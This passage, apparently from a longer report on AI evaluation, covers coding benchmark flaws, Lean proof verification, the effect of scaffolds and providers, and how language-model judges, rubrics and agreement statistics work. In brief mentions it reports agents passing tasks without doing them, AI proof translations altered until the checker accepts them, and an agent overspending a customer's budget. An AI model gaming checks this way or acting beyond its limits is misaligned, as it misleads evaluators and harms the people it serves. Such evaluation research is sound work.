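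Some of those patches were clearly false passes, because they didn't fix the bug or they broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests do not measure. Whether these count as false passes depends on whether the score is meant to measure working code or code a maintainer would accept. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

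METR found few false fails. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 items, and judged that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one item. OpenAI's audit, which seems to contradict this, deliberately chose items that a model kept failing. METR's maintainers could also reject a patch that worked but was badly written, so METR's count would miss cases where the tests had wrongly failed such a patch.

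OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public items. Later in 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the items are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious items. Five engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The true number may be higher, because neither review covered the items the filter had not flagged.

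Leading models nevertheless pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, which is possible because some broken items can still be passed. Some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers considered the most common problem in 9.4% of all items. A system can also guess what an incomplete description left out.

### Proof checkers

Fixed rules give the strongest guarantees in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the axioms. This check covers the whole proof, whereas unit tests run a program on only a few inputs.

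On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, which is too much for any person to read. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on the basis of four checks:

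1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it, including two whose developers have proved that they cannot accept a false proof.

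Even the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took only hours of computing to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through.

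Software can carry out the last three checks, but the first requires people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as properly written. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false statement, but if it had made the theorem easier instead, a system could have proved the wrong theorem and passed.

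Checking that a formal statement is the right one can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anyone who wants to check the statement must read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

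A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but anyone relying on the written proof has to check it separately.

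These limits matter less when testers use Lean to grade AI systems. People can vet each statement once, before any system attempts it, and the checker can then grade any number of attempts. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution that proves the given statement, even if the code is unreadable. Few subjects allow this kind of grading. The health body, for example, can't derive good advice about blood-pressure tablets from axioms.

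### Scaffolds and providers

Even if a rule grades every output correctly, the score depends on how the tester set up the system. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. According to the news site The Decoder, the two models' results ranged from about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. The best published score on the test rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so changing the scaffold can shift a score by about as much as a year of progress at that rate.

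Giving every model the same scaffold makes a comparison fairer, but which model does better can still depend on the scaffold chosen. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried two scaffolds for web browsing. Anthropic's models did better with one and OpenAI's with the other. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and the best commercial products for measuring how much AI can do. Testers also change their scaffolds over time. Epoch AI warns of a major upgrade in February 2026 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the test "Flawed".

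The wording of the instructions has less effect on simpler tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance.

The choice of provider mattered more. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies' APIs and found differences between providers for every model. New models were affected more than established ones. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once, some cut answers off, and some set a lower maximum answer length than they advertised. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort was lost between two companies, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the errors persisted after three retries. It doesn't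 normally do this in its published results, so the experiment shows what can happen when a tester never looks at the errors.

Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. Kapoor and colleagues report that on the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, Together AI began serving it under the same name as the old one.

### What the logs of agents contain

Kapoor and colleagues also searched their agents' transcripts for problems that the scores don't show. They applied Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that the researchers have described, to 1,634 transcripts from three tests.

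Many agents ran into faults in their test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, this happened in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. In SciCode, the test of scientific programming, it happened in 44% of failed runs and 28% of successful ones. Agents can evidently get past some of these faults, and the researchers could not tell how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without them.

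Other agents failed because of contradictory instructions. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write something and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some agents explained what was missing, and the grader scored the explanation as an answer. Agents also sometimes passed without doing the task.

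In a fourth set of transcripts, from the airline part of τ-bench, the researchers found that the worked examples the test's official scaffold shows the agent included items from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold and had to discard all the results. In the same transcripts, agents paid for flights with the wrong credit card, and one charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000. A pass-or-fail rule gives an agent that does this the same zero as one that gives up, although a real airline would much prefer the one that gives up.

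Because Docent uses a language model to read the logs, the researchers checked 116 of its flags by hand. They confirmed between 87% and 100% of them, depending on the test. They did not measure how many problems Docent had missed, which would have required people to read long transcripts that it had not flagged.

### Are scores from fixed rules objective?

A common argument for fixed rules is that their scores are objective because applying a rule involves no opinion. This is true only if the same output always gets the same verdict, nobody's opinion affects that verdict, and the score reflects the ability people take it to measure.

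Rules do mostly give the same verdict each time. The exceptions arise when something around the rule changes, as with the websites in OSWorld.

People write the rules, so their opinions still affect the verdict. Somebody decided that an unchanged airline database meant success, and somebody chose the name `get_annotation`, which every later solution then had to use. Deciding whether an item is broken also takes judgement, which is why OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro counted 249 and 200 broken items. Lean leaves much less room for opinion, but people still have to agree on the statement being proved and trust the checkers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, since Friedman has not studied the proofs personally.

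The last premise often fails too. Even if a rule graded every patch perfectly, a score on SWE-bench Verified would depend on the model, the scaffold and the provider together, and most readers will attribute it to the model alone.

An advantage of fixed rules is that they apply the same standard to every system, and anyone with access to the code can read that standard. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified could identify the exact line that rejected good patches. A judge model's instructions are just as easy to read, but a tester can't predict the judge's verdict from them.

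## How a language model grades an answer

Testing software grades an answer by sending a text to a judge model and looking for a verdict in its reply. How testers set up this exchange affects which faults the judge can find and what its scores mean.

### One grading, step by step

Suppose the person who took a blood-pressure tablet twice gets this answer from one of the health body's chatbots: "Don't take any more tablets today, and take your next one at the usual time tomorrow. You may feel dizzy, so sit down and drink some water. One extra tablet won't do you any harm." Most of this is reasonable, but a nurse would object to the last sentence, because a double dose of some blood-pressure medicines is dangerous. The chatbot should have asked which medicine it was and named the symptoms that need urgent help, such as fainting.

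Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published instructions for grading an answer like this one. With them, the grading runs as follows:

1. The software fills in a template with the instructions, the patient's question and the chatbot's answer. Markers show where the answer begins and ends. The judge sees none of the other answers it has graded.
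2. The instructions tell the judge to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
3. The judge writes a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets.
4. A few lines of code find the brackets and store the number.

The last step fails when the judge does not follow the required format. This happened with an early Claude model in 1.2% to 3.8% of the comparisons that Zheng and colleagues gave it, depending on the wording of the instructions. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, requires its judge to fill in a fixed form, retries when the form is unreadable, and reports any that remain as failed gradings. Recording them as zeros would penalize the chatbot for the judge's mistake.

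Some testers calculate a score from the judge's probabilities instead of using the number it writes. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and with open models a tester can read these directly. If the judge puts 60% on "7", 30% on "6" and 10% on "8", the average score is 6.8. The probabilities also show how close the judge came to a different score. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses this method with two judges that score on a 1–5 scale.

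### Four ways to grade the same answer

Graded with a single score, the answer about the tablets might well get a 7, since it is clear, polite and mostly right. A single score is easy to produce and average, and it usually reveals an answer that is off-topic or absurd. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot lost three points for a missing warning or for clumsy style. Zheng and colleagues also caution that single scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when testers switch to another judge model.

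Missing information is particularly hard for judges to notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three judge models on 540 chatbot answers to medical questions, for which clinicians had recorded every omission and how much harm it could do. The judges graded the answers for completeness on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale and with a checklist. For every combination of judge and grading method, the chance that a randomly chosen complete answer scored above a randomly chosen incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.50. The checklist did no better than the scales, but a model had written its criteria. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

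In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Suppose a second chatbot replies: "Which tablet was it? Some are risky in a double dose, so call a pharmacist or a poisons line now, and get urgent help if you faint." This reply makes the gaps in the first answer much easier to see, so the judge will probably choose the second, even if it would have given both a 7 when grading them separately. But a comparison doesn't show whether the winner is good, because one of two dangerous answers can still win. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice.

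In *reference-guided grading*, the judge also gets a reference answer, for example one written by a nurse, so it can catch errors it would otherwise miss. Zheng and colleagues give an example of a judge going wrong without one. The question asked for the total of a bill for books, which was $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as the judge, calculated 100 + 90 + 90 as 295 and marked the second chatbot correct. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question without showing it the two answers, it got $280.

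On ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures only to 6, because it often copied the chatbots' mistakes into its own working. Giving it a reference solution that it had produced separately reduced them to 3. A 2026 model should be able to solve these problems, but a plausible wrong answer could still mislead it on a question it finds hard. On open questions, a judge with a reference answer may mark down good advice because the reference is worded differently or recommends something else.

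The fourth way is a rubric, which replaces the overall verdict with several small ones. Suppose the nurses wrote these criteria for the question about the tablets, with points for each:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which medicine it was | +7 | No |
| Names symptoms that call for urgent help | +9 | No |
| Says not to take another tablet today | +5 | Yes |
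| Says to take the next dose at the usual time | +4 | Yes |
| Claims that a double dose is harmless | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 point out of a possible 25, or 4%. The same text might get 7 out of 10 for general quality, and the table shows why its rubric score is so much lower. The weakness of a rubric is that it covers only what somebody thought of. If the chatbot had also recommended grapefruit juice, which interacts with some blood-pressure medicines, its score would still be 4%.

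### The first agreement study

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people as a judge of models' answers. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Six models answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

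GPT-4 and a human voter agreed 85% of the time when both picked a winner, compared with 81% for two human voters. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers concluded that a strong model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

The 85% figure covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes on the first question of each conversation, because the researchers dropped every tie and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs, so a health body comparing 1,000 chatbots of similar quality should expect agreement nearer 70%. The votes also recorded which answer people liked, and the researchers acknowledge that they largely neglected safety.

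The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time when neither declared a tie. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million two years later.

### Rubrics in HealthBench

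HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, is close to what the health body needs. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote grading criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gets 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

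*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It covered 3,474 overviews and 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per overview. GPT-4.1 received each criterion in a separate request, together with the question and the overview, and decided whether the overview met it. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, a difference that would not be visible in a single score.

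Total scores depend on how testers add up the points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench scores each conversation as a percentage, which can be negative, and then averages the percentages with equal weight. *Prosa* (2026), a test built from real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, pools all the criteria instead, so a question with 20 criteria counts ten times as much as one with two. Long answers also have more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases for clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

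OpenAI checked the judge against physicians, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the criteria an answer meets and the criteria it doesn't. A perfect score is 1. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. It therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though they often disagreed about the same answer.

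That check used only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations and made up 15% of the criteria in the study of AI Overviews. Physicians wrote each of the other 85% for a single conversation, and the 0.707 doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 applies those.

Grading criteria separately also takes many requests. At 12 criteria per answer, the health body's 500,000 answers would need 6 million a month. *Prosa* puts all of a question's criteria into one request to save money. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly judges them one at a time to avoid a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion influences the grade on the next. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested both methods on the work of research and coding agents and found that grading criteria in batches is more efficient but less accurate.

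Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't always improve grading. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics written by models and found that most had at least seven criteria, many of them overlapping. Randomly deleting one to three criteria from the data used to train a judge lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. In a rubric with points, overlapping criteria would reward or penalize the same thing twice. Complex grading methods may not be worth the effort either. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a RAND tool for testing judges, cites studies in which a simple rubric grader did as well as more complex ones or better.

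### PaperBench and the price of a judge

PaperBench, the test in which agents reproduce published machine-learning research, has much longer rubrics. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) divided 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, each of which an agent passes or fails. For each paper, they spent several weeks on the rubric and worked with one of the original authors.

The criteria form a tree, with the whole paper at the top, its main contributions below it, and details such as whether the code rounds a number correctly at the bottom. The judge grades only the bottom level, and each item above that gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a contribution has one part with weight 3 and a score of 50%, and another with weight 1 and a score of 100%, the contribution scores 62.5%. An agent can therefore earn credit for a partial reproduction.

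For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the criterion and the agent's files. If the files are too long, it first ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten. To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's. They estimate that an expert needs about 12 hours to grade one attempt, which costs $1,200 at $100 an hour.

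| Judge model | F1 against human graders | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which grades all 20 papers for $1,320. With o1, grading would cost $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent being tested. In the table, GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and made more mistakes, so a higher price doesn't guarantee a better judge.

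The judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83 on average, but it scored 0.94 on criteria about whether the agent's results match the paper and only 0.72 on criteria about whether the code looks correct. Agents earned nearly all their credit on the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, met 35.4% of the code requirements and 0.7% of the results requirements, so its total depended mostly on the kind of verdict the judge got wrong most often.

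### From pairwise verdicts to ratings

Pairwise verdicts need another step before they give each system a number. The usual method is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likens its use on chatbots to ranking sports teams. Each system has a rating r, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

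This is the curve from item response theory, with a rival's strength in place of an item's difficulty. Software finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A's rating is 1.10 higher than B's, because the odds are 3 to 1 and exp(1.10) is about 3. If B beats C equally often, A's rating is 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

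*Elo ratings*, familiar from chess, use the same curve on a different scale, where a win rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of about 191 points. In the online version, the software updates both ratings after each vote, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists both among the methods Chatbot Arena has used.

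Both methods assume that a system's strength is a single number. But a judge can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, perhaps because it based each choice on a different fault. No set of ratings can reproduce such a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines these cycles by having GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models.

### Too many pairs

With 1,000 chatbots there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Comparing every pair on all 500 questions would take almost 250 million gradings a month, or twice that if each pair is graded in both orders. Scoring each answer on its own would take only 500,000 gradings a month.

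Comparing every system with the same baseline requires the fewest comparisons and brings the number back to 500,000. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one example, Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena with those of another version of GPT-4. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that, for 22 models and 750 questions, using a baseline required 16,500 comparisons per judge, while comparing every pair of models required 173,250.

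The drawback is that the results depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose two chatbots have ratings 3 and 4 units above the baseline's. They beat it 95% and 98% of the time, so only 3 percentage points separate them. With a baseline halfway between the two, their win rates would be 38% and 62%. A very weak or very strong baseline therefore wastes most of the comparisons, and *Mediocrity is the key* recommends a middling one. Cycles cause another problem, because a chatbot may rank higher against one baseline than against another of the same strength.

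Designers can also choose each pair based on earlier results, as adaptive tests do with questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a tournament in which each new model is compared with only a few of those already ranked, and that number grows with the logarithm of the total number of models. For 1,000 chatbots this would mean roughly 9,000 pairs, or 4.5 million comparisons. That is nine times as many as comparing each chatbot with a single baseline, but less than 2% of the number needed to compare every pair.

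Counting wins is unfair when systems have faced different opponents. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of each opponent, though the benefit can be modest. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which compares exam questions rather than chatbots, reports that the two methods gave almost identical rankings when all pairs were available and Bradley–Terry was slightly better on a subset.

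Adaptive selection also makes error bars harder to calculate. Standard formulas assume that comparisons are independent, but here earlier verdicts determine which systems are compared next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a method that accounts for this while combining human votes with cheaper verdicts from a judge.

### The choice of scale

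Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem with comparing pairs, but testers then have to choose a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters. Twelve graduate students and six models graded the same 150 items from six existing datasets, once each on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Graders could use fractions, so they could be equally precise on all three.

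The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one group is consistently harsher. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The average gap between students and models was 11.1% of the scale's length on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10, so the practical difference between these two scales was small.

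The best scale also varied between datasets. On the MT-Bench items, 0–10 gave the highest agreement, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5. Each dataset supplied only 25 items, which is too few to show which scale is best for any one kind of question. The choice of judge affected agreement more than the choice of scale. On 0–5, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B, a small model, to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

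Changing the scale halfway through a series of tests is riskier. When the researchers converted each model's scores to a common range, the three sets matched closely on moral choices (0.958 on average) but much less closely on MT-Bench (0.740). A judge that gives an open-ended answer 4 out of 5 will not necessarily give it 8 out of 10, so the health body can't simply double March's scores to compare them with April's.

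## Agreement with people and repeatability of verdicts

Once the health body has chosen a judge, a rubric and a scale, it can test the judge on a few hundred answers before using it to grade 500,000 a month. It can have nurses grade the same answers, have the judge grade them a second time, and repeat pairwise comparisons with the order of the two answers swapped. These checks measure different things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

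### The measurements

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If nurses judge 95 of 100 answers safe, a model that marks every answer safe agrees with them on 95% of the answers but misses all five unsafe ones.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If both graders fail half the answers, they would agree half the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70.

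Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the judge. A judge with a false pass rate and a false fail rate of 10% each agrees with the nurses on 90% of any set of answers, but its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are bad and 0.43 if only 5% are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because nearly all the human labels in its validation sets are the same. It reports raw agreement along with two statistics that are less sensitive to the mix.

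*Repeatability* is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again. *Position bias* is a grader's tendency to prefer the answer in one position. Testers show each pair in both orders and measure how far the first position's share of wins is from one half, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. They also report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. *Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Testers often measure it by correlating the verdict with the difference in length between the two answers.

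Three useless judges show how weakly these measurements are related. The table assumes that the answers appear in random order and that nobody declares a tie.

| Judge | Same verdict on regrading | Position bias | Length bias | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0 | Very high | Depends on how often people prefer long answers |
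| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | None | 0 |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats reliability as several separate properties, including whether the software could read the judge's verdict.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of judges, with about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. The 21 judges came from nine providers and ranged from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with people's preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with one answer marked as better.

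On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was only 0.376 to 0.511. Kappa was higher on RewardBench (0.616 to 0.898), and on JudgeBench it ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Position bias on MT-Bench ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Here are six of the judges, with repeatability, position bias and flip rate measured on MT-Bench:

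| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
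| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |

The repeatability column uses *Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but also had the most position bias, which makes it a milder case of the judge that always picks the first answer.

MiniMax M2.7 has a small average position bias, but it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Some of these flips favoured the first position and some the second, so they cancelled out in the average, and a tester who publishes only that average would miss them. This judge also had the lowest repeatability, so part of its flip rate is probably inconsistency unrelated to position.

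The judges' ranking changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Part of this is noise, because judges next to each other in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, and sampling error alone is about 0.015. But some real differences also don't show up on MT-Bench. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606, while on MT-Bench it hardly moved (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). A health body that chose its judge by MT-Bench could easily end up with one that predicts people's preferences well but is poor at spotting wrong answers.

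RewardBench's standard software puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore have a raw agreement of 100%, and every judge would have a kappa of exactly 0 because the human label never varies. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the positions to make either measure meaningful.

Every judge ran at temperature 0, with one set of instructions and with reasoning switched off or minimized. The newest judge dates from March 2026. Current models that reason before answering may well do better.

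### How much of the gap is due to chance

The paper's main finding is that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 33 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. In its example, a judge with a reported agreement of 85% has a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to raw agreement not accounting for chance.

Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. With two balanced labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, as above. With three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is one third and kappa would be 0.78. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. That would require very lopsided labels, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

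The missing part is ties. The raw figure leaves out every item that people called a tie. The paper treats MT-Bench as a three-way choice when it discusses kappa, and the numbers fit if kappa covers the tied items too. A kappa of 0.48 with three balanced labels corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%. That is almost exactly the figure that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. On their numbers, the gap breaks down like this:

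| Step | Result | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without ties | 85% | |
| Agreement with ties included | 66% | 19 points |
| Kappa, with chance agreement of one third | 0.49 | 17 points |

So a little under half of the gap comes from correcting for chance, and the rest comes from comparing two different sets of items. This split is approximate because Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. RewardBench provides a check because its pairs have no ties. Its best judge had a raw agreement of 95.6%. Assuming two balanced labels, the formula converts this to 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90.

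Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. Two graders who each label 95% of items "safe" agree by chance on 90.5% of items, compared with 50% if they use both labels equally often.

Publishing kappa is still good advice. But a kappa of 0.48 doesn't overturn the original finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, because the same correction for chance agreement gives the human voters, who agreed on 63% of items with ties included, a kappa of about 0.45.

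Ties had a similar effect in *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. The judge matched 72.4% of the human votes that named a winner, but when ties were included as a third verdict, agreement fell to between 51% and 53% and kappa was at most 0.28. Agreement was close to 50% when the judge scored the two figures within two points of each other, but rose to 87% when the gap was more than ten points.

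Excluding ties makes a judge's agreement with people look higher, because ties are most common where the choice is hardest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena. Judges also differ in how often they declare ties, from 3% to 31% of the 400 MT-Bench items in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing bias. The best kappa in that study with ties included was 0.549.

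A mismatch in tie rates can lower kappa even when a judge and a person agree on every winner, but it is not always the main problem. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, attributes its judge's low kappa to such a mismatch. Moving the judge from a 3-point to a 5-point rubric roughly halved its tie rate, bringing it in line with people's, but kappa rose only from 0.073 to 0.082. The judge and the people must therefore have disagreed mostly about who won.

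### Grading the same answer again

Estimates of repeatability vary widely, mainly because testers use different settings. At temperature 0, the judges in the study of 21 models had alphas between 0.888 and 0.992 on MT-Bench, and slightly lower on the harder JudgeBench.

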